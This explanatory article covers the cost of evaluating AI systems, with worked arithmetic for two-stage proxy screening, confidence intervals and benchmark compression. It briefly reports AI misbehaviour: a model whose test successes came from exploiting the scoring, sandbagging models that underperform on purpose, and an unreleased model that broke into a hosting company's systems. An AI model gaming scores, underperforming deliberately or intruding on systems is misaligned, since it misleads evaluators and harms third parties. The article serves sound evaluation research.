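# Designing behavioural evaluations of AI systems under cost constraints: proxy tests, test schedules and joint assessment of capability and alignment

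## What behavioural evaluations measure and what they cost

A behavioural evaluation is a test that judges an AI system by its outputs and actions, not its internal computations. For example, a tester might give a model fifty bugs from real software projects and count how many of its repairs pass the projects' own checks. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers use such tests to find out whether a model could do something dangerous and whether it is inclined to. The tests that give the most assurance are slow and expensive, and companies change their models often, so evaluators cannot run the full set on every version. They have to decide which cheaper tests to trust between full runs, and when to pay for the expensive ones regardless.

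### Capability, alignment and the decisions that depend on them

The main distinction in *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, is between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A capability evaluation measures the first by pushing the model to do its best, for instance by giving it hacking tools and many attempts at breaking into a practice network. An alignment evaluation, which many researchers call a propensity evaluation, measures the second by giving the model a choice. For example, a tester might set it a job that it can finish only by cheating, and count how often it cheats instead of reporting failure. A model that could write malicious code but never does so unasked would look alarming in a capability evaluation and harmless in an alignment evaluation, and both results would be correct.

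Capability results depend heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and compute that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a programming task from a bare prompt may pass once the tester lets it run its own code and retry after errors, so weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Strong elicitation costs money, and much of the effort goes into the scaffold (or harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to recover from mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to call a score a lower bound if performance was still rising at the largest budget they tried.

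Evaluators also have to mark the results. This is nearly free when a program can check the answers. Otherwise, evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's behaviour against written criteria. In PaperBench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, a judge model marks the attempts against 8,316 criteria.

Every result applies to one checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, saved 154 checkpoints of each of its Pythia models so that others could study how abilities develop. A company's response to a result often depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. For example, it might promise to withhold any model that can, without help, carry out a network attack that would take an expert a week.

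In a 2024 example protocol, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tied scores to four decisions about whether a company may keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which someone could steal), use the model internally, deploy it, or build a stronger version with, say, four times the effective compute. In each case, the company may also go ahead on condition that it adds safeguards first. These decisions arise at very different rates. A company releases a model once or a few times, but it could in principle reconsider whether to continue training at every checkpoint.

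### Where the money goes

Model usage is the most visible cost. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, reads far more than it writes because the usual scaffold resends the whole task history at every step. If each step adds c tokens, a run of n steps makes the model read about cn²/2 tokens, so a run twice as long costs roughly four times as much. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the model reads about 5 million tokens, which costs about $50 at the $10 per million input tokens that Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, lists for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Providers discount text they have just processed (by 90% for Astra), which reduces the cost to about $6. Capping the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during a task, saves money but also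 changes the ability that testers measure, as the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability*.

The fullest public account of such spending comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000, at token prices of 24 September 2025, on 21,730 rollouts, each of which is one attempt by one agent at one task. The rollouts covered nine benchmarks and nine models, from GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 down to cheap ones like Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average cost was less than $2 a rollout, but costs varied widely. The most expensive run on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web search and several steps of reasoning, cost $2,829. It used o3 in HAL's general-purpose scaffold and scored 28.5%. HAL's results page for the model, *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, also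 lists a run with a different scaffold that cost $136 and scored 32.7%, so the much-quoted $2,829 is at least partly due to a poor scaffold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median GAIA run at $140, and the total for a slightly later copy of HAL's data at about $46,000 for 242 runs.

Longer tasks cost more to evaluate. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, puts the cost of one pass through PaperBench at about $9,500. Most of that goes to running an agent built on o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, at $400 per paper. Grading by o3-mini adds $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice the cost of running the agent, so the choice of judge can affect the budget more than the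 choice of model under test.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the obvious hope is that prices have since fallen. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected newer figures in June 2026 for one pass of three more recent models, all in the same scaffold:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
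| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 500 | $735 | $460 | $810 |
| Commit0 (building code libraries) | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 |
| GAIA | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |

On SWE-bench Verified, that is $1.43 to $1.87 per task, below the median of $3.26 in HAL's data for a 50-task subset, though the comparison is loose because the scaffolds differ. Still, a full pass with a frontier model costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars, about the same as a year earlier. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that running its Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks, cost about $4,800 for Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort and about $1,200 for GPT-5.5 at medium effort, and that both got the same score. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the index, at $3.26 and $7.63 per task respectively.

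The price of an agent test depends mostly on how long the agent has to work, so some tests are cheap. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance work, has forty short tasks, and running each of them five times would cost about $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8. That is under 30 cents an attempt, compared with $400 for one attempt at a PaperBench paper. The $57 estimate uses token counts measured on a cheaper model, and a model that reasons at length would use more tokens.

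Human baselines, the results of people who attempt the same tasks, can cost far more than running a model. For RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research problems, experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, or 568 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is nearly $57,000, while the Hugging Face article puts the computing for one pass of a model through the suite at $140 to $840. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that frontier models do tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. Evaluators pay for a baseline once per task and can reuse it for other models. But as models improve, evaluators need longer tasks with new baselines, and they have not kept up. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

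Evaluations also take expert time. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. Under METR's protocol, someone reads the transcript of every run that fell short of full marks, to check that the agent failed at the task and not because of a broken tool. Successful runs need reading too. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR disqualified them. A fully automatic evaluation would have saved the reviewers' time but produced an estimate about twice as high.

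Of the resources an evaluation uses, calendar time is the hardest to replace with money. Kapoor and colleagues cut a benchmark from weeks to hours by spreading it over hundreds of virtual machines, but this doesn't shorten the individual tasks, some of which are long. MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of machine-learning engineering, gives the agent 24 hours for each of 75 competitions, and laboratory trials with human participants take much longer. Waiting for results delays revenue from a finished model, and a model still in training will have changed by the time they arrive.

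### Repeating runs

Nearly all of these prices are for a single attempt at each task. The top entries on HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard, for instance, list one run each. METR found that success can vary a lot between identical runs, even when the randomness setting for the model's text generation is zero.

How much repetition helps depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose a benchmark has m tasks and the agent attempts each one k times. Write B for the variance of its true success rates across tasks, and W for the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. The variance of the average score is then

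B/m + W/(mk)

and repeats shrink only the second term. Take 50 tasks, half of which the agent solves 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, so that B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. If the tester cares about these 50 tasks only, say to compare two checkpoints on them, the standard error comes from the second term alone, and eight attempts bring it down from 4.2 percentage points to 1.5. If the tasks are a sample of everything the agent might face, both terms count, and the same eight attempts only bring it from 7.1 points to 5.9. Spending the money on 400 different tasks would bring it to 2.5, provided someone has written 400 tasks. At HAL's median price for the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, either purchase raises the bill from $163 to about $1,300.

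Testing whether an agent succeeds every time requires repeated runs of each task. Hugging Face cites an agent whose success rate on τ-bench, a customer-service test, fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success and attempts were independent, the second figure would be 0.6⁸, or under 2%. So the agent was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run can't reveal.

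Making eight attempts at every task would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. Both totals are projections by multiplication. A tester with a specific decision to make can often spend less. METR's rule was to repeat the tasks only while the 95% confidence interval still included the threshold, with a correction for stopping early. A model far below the threshold may need one pass, while one close to it may need more than eight.

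### Why small sums still bind

METR's 2024 protocol assumed a much larger budget than HAL's. It described an evaluation of autonomous abilities that a small team could complete in around a month for a few million dollars, which METR regarded as relatively cheap next to training a frontier model. HAL's $40,000 comes to about $4,400 per model, so METR was allowing several hundred times as much. HAL compares agents on public benchmarks, while METR wanted to put a bound on catastrophic risk. METR's protocol therefore called for private tasks, some equivalent to weeks or months of human work, such as finding a hole in a network and writing a worm to exploit it. It also called for a separate round of elicitation on practice tasks before the real test. METR said at the time that a model scoring below a one-hour task length was unlikely to pose a substantial risk. GPT-5.4's six hours, on a later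 version of the measure, is well above the range where that reassurance applied.

A few million dollars is small compared with the cost of the largest training runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the most expensive runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. One $3 million assessment is 1% of the cost of a $300 million run, but twenty are 20%, and testing 154 checkpoints, as many as each Pythia model has, would cost $462 million, more than the training itself. Time is an even tighter limit, since at a month per assessment one team can test only twelve checkpoints a year. Even ordinary benchmarks can be expensive relative to training when the models are small. The Hugging Face article quotes an analysis of Pythia which found that evaluating the checkpoints may cost more than pretraining did. Teams building agents also test again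 after each change to the prompt or scaffold, which Shi and colleagues say happens dozens of times in a development cycle.

Compressing benchmarks to fewer tasks helps somewhat, but in 2024 METR wanted cheaper approximations with a roughly known relationship to the full evaluation, so that developers could keep the full evaluation for the highest-stakes situations.

These costs are harder for outside evaluators to bear. A developer can absorb the cost of testing into its training budget and runs its own model on its own or rented hardware, while a university group has no training budget and usually pays list price. A three-run comparison of six models on PaperBench, a fairly ordinary design for a publishable study, would cost more than $150,000. Outsiders also pay to repeat the same tests. After the developer runs a benchmark, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each rerun part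 of it, because hardly anyone publishes task-by-task results in a form that others can use.

HAL has paused adding new models while its staff work on reliability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that by October 2026 HAL's data covered 54 models, only nine of which appeared on every benchmark, and attributes such gaps to the expense of agent evaluations.

Waiting for prices to fall would make testing affordable but too late to be useful. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a 2025 talk, Cottier guessed that thorough and timely testing of frontier models would cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. He also estimated that the price of any given level of performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, a range so wide that only the direction is reliable. An evaluator who waits a year can probably afford the test, but by then anyone who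 wants to misuse the capability can probably afford to use it too.

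## Using a cheap test to decide when an expensive one is needed

A developer that can't afford a full assessment of every checkpoint has to choose which ones to assess. The usual approach is to give every checkpoint a proxy test, a cheap test whose result stands in for that of a more expensive one, and to pay for the full assessment only if the proxy score is worrying. Doctors similarly order a biopsy only for patients whose scan looks suspicious. Testing in two stages can save a lot of money, but a model will sometimes pass the proxy test when the full assessment would have found a problem. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how often that happens and how serious the consequences are.

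### The arithmetic of two stages

The calculation uses three probabilities. Sensitivity is the share of models over the capability threshold that the proxy flags. Specificity is the share of models under the threshold that it clears. The prior probability is the chance, before any testing, that a checkpoint has crossed the threshold. A developer might estimate it from the previous model's results and the amount of training since.

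In an invented example, a checkpoint has a 10% chance of having crossed a threshold. The proxy has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity and costs $5,000. The full assessment costs $500,000 and is treated, for now, as never wrong. Out of 1,000 such checkpoints, 100 have crossed, and the proxy flags 95 of them. It also flags 180 (20%) of the 900 that have not crossed. So it flags 275 checkpoints, or 27.5%, and only 34.5% of those have crossed. Most flags are false alarms, even with a fairly accurate proxy, because nine times as many checkpoints are below the threshold as above it.

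The expected cost per checkpoint is $5,000 plus 27.5% of $500,000, or $142,500, compared with $500,000 for assessing everything. This saves $357,500 per checkpoint but misses the 5 checkpoints in 1,000 that have crossed without raising a flag. Dividing the saving by that 0.5% gives $71.5 million. If a missed crossing costs more than that on average, the developer should assess every checkpoint.

In general, if p is the prior probability, s the sensitivity, t the specificity, c the price of the proxy and C the price of the full assessment, the expected cost is

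c + C[ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)]

and the chance of a missed crossing is p(1 − s).

The $71.5 million figure has to be an average over many harmless misses and a few terrible ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage would be $200 billion, a miss costs $71.5 million on average when it raises the chance of that damage by about 1 in 2,800. A miss could easily raise the chance by more than that if the public can use the model. A miss matters much less for a checkpoint that stays inside the company and faces another test in a few weeks, provided the next test doesn't repeat the mistake. So the same proxy could be good enough for deciding whether to continue training but not nearly good enough for deciding whether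 to release.

The prior probability matters about as much as the quality of the proxy. With the same proxy and the same prices, the results are:

| Chance of having crossed | Checkpoints flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Missed crossings | Expected cost | Cost of a miss that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 4.6% | 0.05% | $108,750 | $782.5 million |
| 10% | 27.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% | $142,500 | $71.5 million |
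| 40% | 50% | 76% | 2% | $255,000 | $12.3 million |

Screening is therefore most useful while models are far from the threshold. As they approach it, a flag is more likely to be correct, but screening saves less money and misses more models that have crossed the threshold. At some point the developer should stop relying on the proxy and go straight to the full assessment. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to models that have not reached a threshold. Versions that the company distils, fine-tunes or compresses from them ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

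### Results that can't change the decision

A test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the developer does. If the developer will release the model whatever the score, or will add safeguards whatever the score, the test is a waste of money except as a record for others.

Adding safeguards without further testing is often a serious option. Suppose the proxy has flagged a checkpoint, so the chance of a crossing is now 34.5%. The company could install safeguards immediately, or spend $500,000 on the full assessment and install them only if the result is positive. Assessing first is cheaper on average only if the safeguards cost more than about $764,000. If they cost $600,000, assessing first costs about $707,000 on average, so the company should install them without the assessment. If the company would instead respond by halting a training run worth hundreds of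 millions of dollars, the full assessment is cheap by comparison.

OpenAI uses a partly similar approach to limit its testing. Its framework covers only deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards don't address. Once the safeguards for a level are in place, another test for that level is unlikely to change what the company does. OpenAI also ran fewer tests when it released GPT-5 in 2025. The "pro" version was the same model using more computing power to answer, so OpenAI treated the ordinary version's results as strong proxies instead of rerunning its safety evaluations. It made an exception for biology, partly because the ordinary version was near a threshold there.

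### Where to set the indicative threshold

A proxy usually produces a score, and the developer has to decide what score counts as a flag. OpenAI calls this cut-off an indicative threshold. It is fixed in advance, and a score that meets it indicates that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Fixing it in advance prevents the developer from seeing the model's score and then setting the cut-off just above it.

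Lowering the indicative threshold catches more crossings but raises more false alarms. Suppose that in the invented example a lower cut-off raises sensitivity from 95% to 99% and reduces specificity from 80% to 60%. The proxy then flags 45.9% of checkpoints, and only 21.6% of those have crossed. The expected cost per checkpoint rises by $92,000 to $234,500, while missed crossings fall from 0.5% to 0.1% of checkpoints. The developer therefore pays an extra $23 million for each miss avoided.

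If a miss costs $50 million, the original proxy costs less overall than assessing every checkpoint, and the lower cut-off costs less than either. At $100 million, a developer who compared only the original proxy with full assessment would choose full assessment, although the lower cut-off would cost less even after counting the remaining misses. Full assessment costs the least of the three only when a miss costs more than $265.5 million. The $71.5 million figure is the break-even point for one proxy at one cut-off, so a developer for whom a miss would cost more than that should try lowering the cut-off before giving up on screening.

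If the cut-off is so low that the cheap test flags every checkpoint, the developer has to run the expensive test on all of them and pays $505,000 in total, $5,000 more than if it had skipped the cheap test.

### Two screens with the same weakness

A developer could also add a second proxy and order the full assessment if either proxy raises a flag. If the second is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a crossing is 0.25% (5% of 5%). Missed crossings fall from 1 in 200 checkpoints to 1 in 4,000. The extra false alarms raise the expected cost to about $222,000. Each avoided miss costs roughly $17 million, which is better value than lowering the cut-off.

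But independence is a very strong assumption. If the tester runs both proxies in the same weak scaffold, a model that needs better tools to show what it can do will fail both. Suppose this shared fault accounts for four of the five percentage points that each proxy misses. Together, the two proxies then miss about 4% of crossings, compared with 5% for one alone. The second proxy still adds almost as much cost as before, mostly from false alarms, so each miss avoided now costs about $78 million. Multiplying the two error rates would give a miss rate of 0.25%, about one-sixteenth of the actual rate.

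Tests can also share faults caused by refusals or sandbagging. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may score badly on every test of dangerous knowledge, and a sandbagging model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI tries to remove the more ordinary faults by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds. It still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

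The choice of proxies can also reduce overlap in what they miss. In late 2026 OpenAI suggested basing industry-wide capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity takes very little computation to measure. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it fails to capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. A second measure of text prediction would also miss those gains. A test that lets the model reason at length would fail for different reasons, so it would complement perplexity better, even if it is less accurate on its own.

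The full assessment can share the proxy's faults, although the example treats it as perfect. If expert testers use the same badly configured model as the automated proxy, they may confirm a wrong result at a hundred times the cost.

### OpenAI's two kinds of evaluation

OpenAI adopted a two-stage system in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that better reasoning methods had let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, so it built automated tests that could keep pace. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

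"Scalable Evaluations" are automated proxy tests with indicative thresholds. For example, the biology tests include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory processes at five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release. "Deep Dives" check the automated results with further evidence. They may include attacks on the model by human experts, consultations with specialists, and laboratory studies by outside evaluators.

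Every model the framework covers takes the automated tests before deployment. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend safeguards straight away or ask for a Deep Dive. If no score has reached its indicative threshold, the group may also conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. A score that reaches its threshold is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a Deep Dive. This discretion lets the group consider evidence that the scores don't reflect, such as signs that a test is broken, but it also means that outsiders can't work out the system's error rates from its rules.

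OpenAI says it wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the invented example, recall is 95% but precision is only 34.5%. Specificity would have to rise from 80% to about 97.4% to raise precision to 80% at the same recall. OpenAI gives no target for precision or recall in its description of the evaluations. Recall matters more for a screening test, because a Deep Dive can correct a false alarm, but nobody may ever investigate a case the test misses.

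That also makes recall hard to measure. If a company gives Deep Dives only to flagged models, it learns how many flags were false but not how many crossings the automated tests missed. In the example, about 1 in 145 of the cleared checkpoints has crossed, so finding one miss by assessing cleared checkpoints at random would cost around $72.5 million on average. OpenAI plans periodic Deep Dives to validate the automated tests, which would help measure recall if some of them cover unflagged models.

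OpenAI's clearest public use of two stages came in August 2026. After a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, a model then in development, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It then gathered more evidence and concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet that level. Experts were involved from the start, so this was not a purely automated screen followed by a human check, but a quick assessment still raised the concern before a slower one resolved it.

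*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that while OpenAI waited for the slower result, it held Astra to its strictest security rules, left a significant number of research jobs paused until they met those rules, and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. The invented example leaves out the cost of such precautions. If they added another $1 million to every flag, the cost of each miss avoided by the lower indicative threshold would triple, from $23 million to $69 million.

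Some critics think OpenAI had already missed a model crossing the Critical threshold by then. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, argued that the model seemed to meet the Critical definition. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions, and later called Astra the first model it had designated at that level. The critics' case is plausible but unproven. A model can meet the definition in two ways. The first is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal, and a weekend of independent hacking might qualify. The second requires working attacks on many hardened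 systems, which a break-in at one company doesn't demonstrate.

The 2025 framework still appears to be in force, though OpenAI has said that it will change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. According to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working at the end of September on a framework for its newer practices, including writing safety arguments before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. As far as public documents show, OpenAI has not published a third version. It was still using the same levels in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies alongside the 2025 framework, sets out how the company meets Californian and European law and keeps the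 two-stage structure.

### Can a cheap test prove danger?

Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2024 that developers should build much harder tests of dangerous capabilities, because the cheap ones will not persuade decision-makers to act. His example is whether a model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The UK's AI Safety Institute had tested models on expert-written biology questions that a web search couldn't easily answer, and the models did about as well as PhD students who had an hour per question. A sceptic can reply that this only tests knowledge, and that laboratory work also requires fixing procedures that go wrong. When the start-up FutureHouse tested that skill, models did far worse than PhD-level researchers. Based on that result, a company could release its model with some confidence.

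But if next year's model passes, the sceptic can say that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask or how to handle a pipette. A trial with beginners in a real laboratory would answer that, but the sceptic could still object that the virus was an easy one, that terrorists rarely have proper laboratories, or that making the virus is only one step in an attack. It is reassuring when a model fails any of these tests, but passing one doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Righetti worried that companies would keep moving to slightly harder tests until models matched experts on all of them, perhaps as soon as 2025 or 2026. Decision-makers might then still find the evidence too weak to justify pausing development or locking down a model's weights.

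Righetti proposed starting from the evidence that would convince people and working backwards. In his ideal trial, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage, and would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves. He accepted that the trial might be impractical or unethical, and that people would still argue over the result, such as whether a 5% success rate was frightening enough or it would take 50%. Whatever the design, he wanted people to agree beforehand on a test that would justify action.

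The sceptic has a point, as the invented proxy shows. A flag multiplies the odds of a crossing by 4.75 (the 95% sensitivity divided by the 20% false alarm rate), which raises the probability from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 3. Someone who would stop a training run only at 90% certainty needs a test whose flag multiplies the odds by 81. At 95% sensitivity, that requires a false alarm rate below 1.2%. More quiz questions are unlikely to achieve this, because the sceptic's objection is to what a quiz can measure.

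But a test can help rule out danger as well as persuade sceptics of it. When the same $5,000 proxy raises no flag, it divides the odds that the model has crossed the threshold by 16, reducing the probability from 10% to 0.7% without a trial with beginners. OpenAI makes this point in its governance framework, noting that some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, even though passing them doesn't establish that it has.

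The reply is right only if the proxy is sensitive, because a failed test rules out danger only if a dangerous model would have passed it. Righetti's own example may not meet this condition. In the FutureHouse study, the human experts could use tools and the models couldn't, so a model with web search might have done much better. Once harmless and dangerous models all pass the proxy, it flags every model and no longer helps the developer decide which ones need the expensive test.

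At that stage a developer can pay for something like Righetti's trial or act without proof. OpenAI has sometimes acted without proof, treating models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even when it had no direct evidence. Its response to Astra in August was costly and came before the final assessment, which suggests that companies will sometimes take such precautions without a conclusive test. But that response also followed a real break-in at another company, which was much harder to dismiss than a test score. It is also easier for a company to adopt a cautious rule for itself than for a government to impose one on companies that dispute the danger, so governments may still need the harder tests.

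## Building cheap proxies for capability tests

Developers can build a proxy for an expensive agent test by running fewer of its tasks, by replacing the tasks with short questions that cost a few cents each, or by stopping each run once the outcome looks certain. All three methods rely on results from models that have already taken the full test, so they work best when the next model resembles the earlier ones.

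### How much a task reveals

Some tasks reveal almost nothing about a model. If every recent model solves a task, the next one probably will too, and the tester has paid to confirm it. Item response theory, a set of statistical models used in exams such as the SAT, measures how much each task reveals. A common version gives the probability that a model solves a task as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

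where θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The number a, called discrimination, sets how quickly the chance rises with ability. It is low for a task that strong models fail almost as often as weak ones, perhaps because the grading is unreliable.

The information that one attempt provides about θ is

a²P(1 − P)

If a = 1, a task that the model has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.25 units of information, while a task with a 5% chance provides 0.0475, about a fifth as much. A tester would need 263 of the harder tasks to estimate ability as precisely as with 50 of the easier ones. Information falls slowly as the chance of success moves away from 50%, and a task with a 30% or 70% chance still provides 84% of the maximum.

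To use the formula, a tester starts with a table of past results, with a row for each model and a column for each task. Software finds the values of a, b and θ that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. To test a new model, the tester runs it on a small selection of the tasks and estimates only its θ, keeping a and b fixed. The formula then gives the model's chance of passing each remaining task. Suppose a model gets 62 of 100 selected questions right on a 1,000-question benchmark, and its predicted chance of success on the other 900 averages 58%. It would be expected to get 522 of those right, so its estimated score is (62 + 522)/1,000, or 58.4%.

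*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used this method, with several kinds of ability instead of one, to estimate scores on MMLU, a set of 14,000 multiple-choice questions, from only 100 of them. The average error was about 2%. Earlier work had found a lot of redundancy in such benchmarks. *Anchor Points* (2023) describes a way to pick a few representative questions, which works because a model's answer to one question often predicts its answers to many others. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) introduced Flash-HELM, which gives every model a quick, rough test and saves the detailed one for the best performers. It ranked models almost the same way as HELM, a large Stanford benchmark, with 100 to 200 times less computation.

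### Running fewer agent tasks

Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and because results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, which doesn't require estimating a or b. On seven benchmarks, this cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified shrank to 21 tasks, which would save about $94 of the $163 that a typical run costs.

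The rankings barely changed, as measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the agents in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. When Ndzomga chose the tasks using agents with some scaffolds and tested them on agents with a different scaffold, the average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.93. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it was 0.98. The Terminal-Bench result is the most convincing because its data cover 101 agents and 23 scaffolds, while the other benchmarks have only two scaffolds each.

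On Terminal-Bench, however, random samples of the same size did as well on average, and even the worst reached 0.96. The filter helped more on benchmarks with less data. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, its rank correlation averaged 0.90, compared with 0.78 for random samples and 0.59 for the worst of them. A developer who runs only one random sample might draw a bad one, so the filter is safer on such benchmarks.

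Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. Ndzomga used a regression to predict each agent's full score from the remaining tasks, and judged it by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² fell from 0.90 when the scaffold could already appear in the data to 0.65 when it was new, while rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, R² for a new scaffold was below zero, so guessing the average score for every agent would have been more accurate, although the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

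The filter fails when few tasks are of medium difficulty. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only 4 of its 65 tasks in the range, and its rank correlation was 0.74. The filter also isn't reliable until 5 to 10 agents, and preferably 15, have run the whole benchmark. A big jump in agents' ability makes the selection obsolete. If a new agent's θ is three units above a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 95% (with a = 1), and the task provides only about a fifth of the information it once did. Ndzomga recommends a full run after such a jump, and advises against ever using the reduced set for claims about absolute capability.

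### Replacing agent tasks with short questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark from its answers to 100 questions from ordinary tests, including logic puzzles, planning problems and instructions to follow exactly. The questions need no agent scaffold, and most cost a cent or two each at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices.

The method starts from 14 models' results on nearly 60,000 candidate questions and on four agent benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, it selects questions in two ways:

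- Local selection picks the questions whose results best match the models' ranking on the agent benchmark.
- Global selection multiplies the strength of that match by a leverage score. To calculate leverage, Song and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a technique that summarises a large table by a few main patterns. A question has high leverage if it contributes a lot to those patterns.

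A regression on each set of questions then turns a new model's answers into a predicted score, and PACE takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the ranking by luck. Song and colleagues show how serious this is by trying Lasso, a standard method that selects the questions and sets their weights in one step. On GAIA, Lasso reproduced the 14 known scores with an average error of 0.02 points. When they left out each model in turn and predicted its score from the other 13, the error was 8.6 points. PACE's error rose much less, from 4.6 points to 5.8. Its results for left-out models on all four benchmarks were:

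| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

Predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error but rank the models least accurately. This can happen when models have similar scores. If 14 models all score between 70% and 76%, guessing 73% for each is never wrong by more than 3 points, but it does not rank them.

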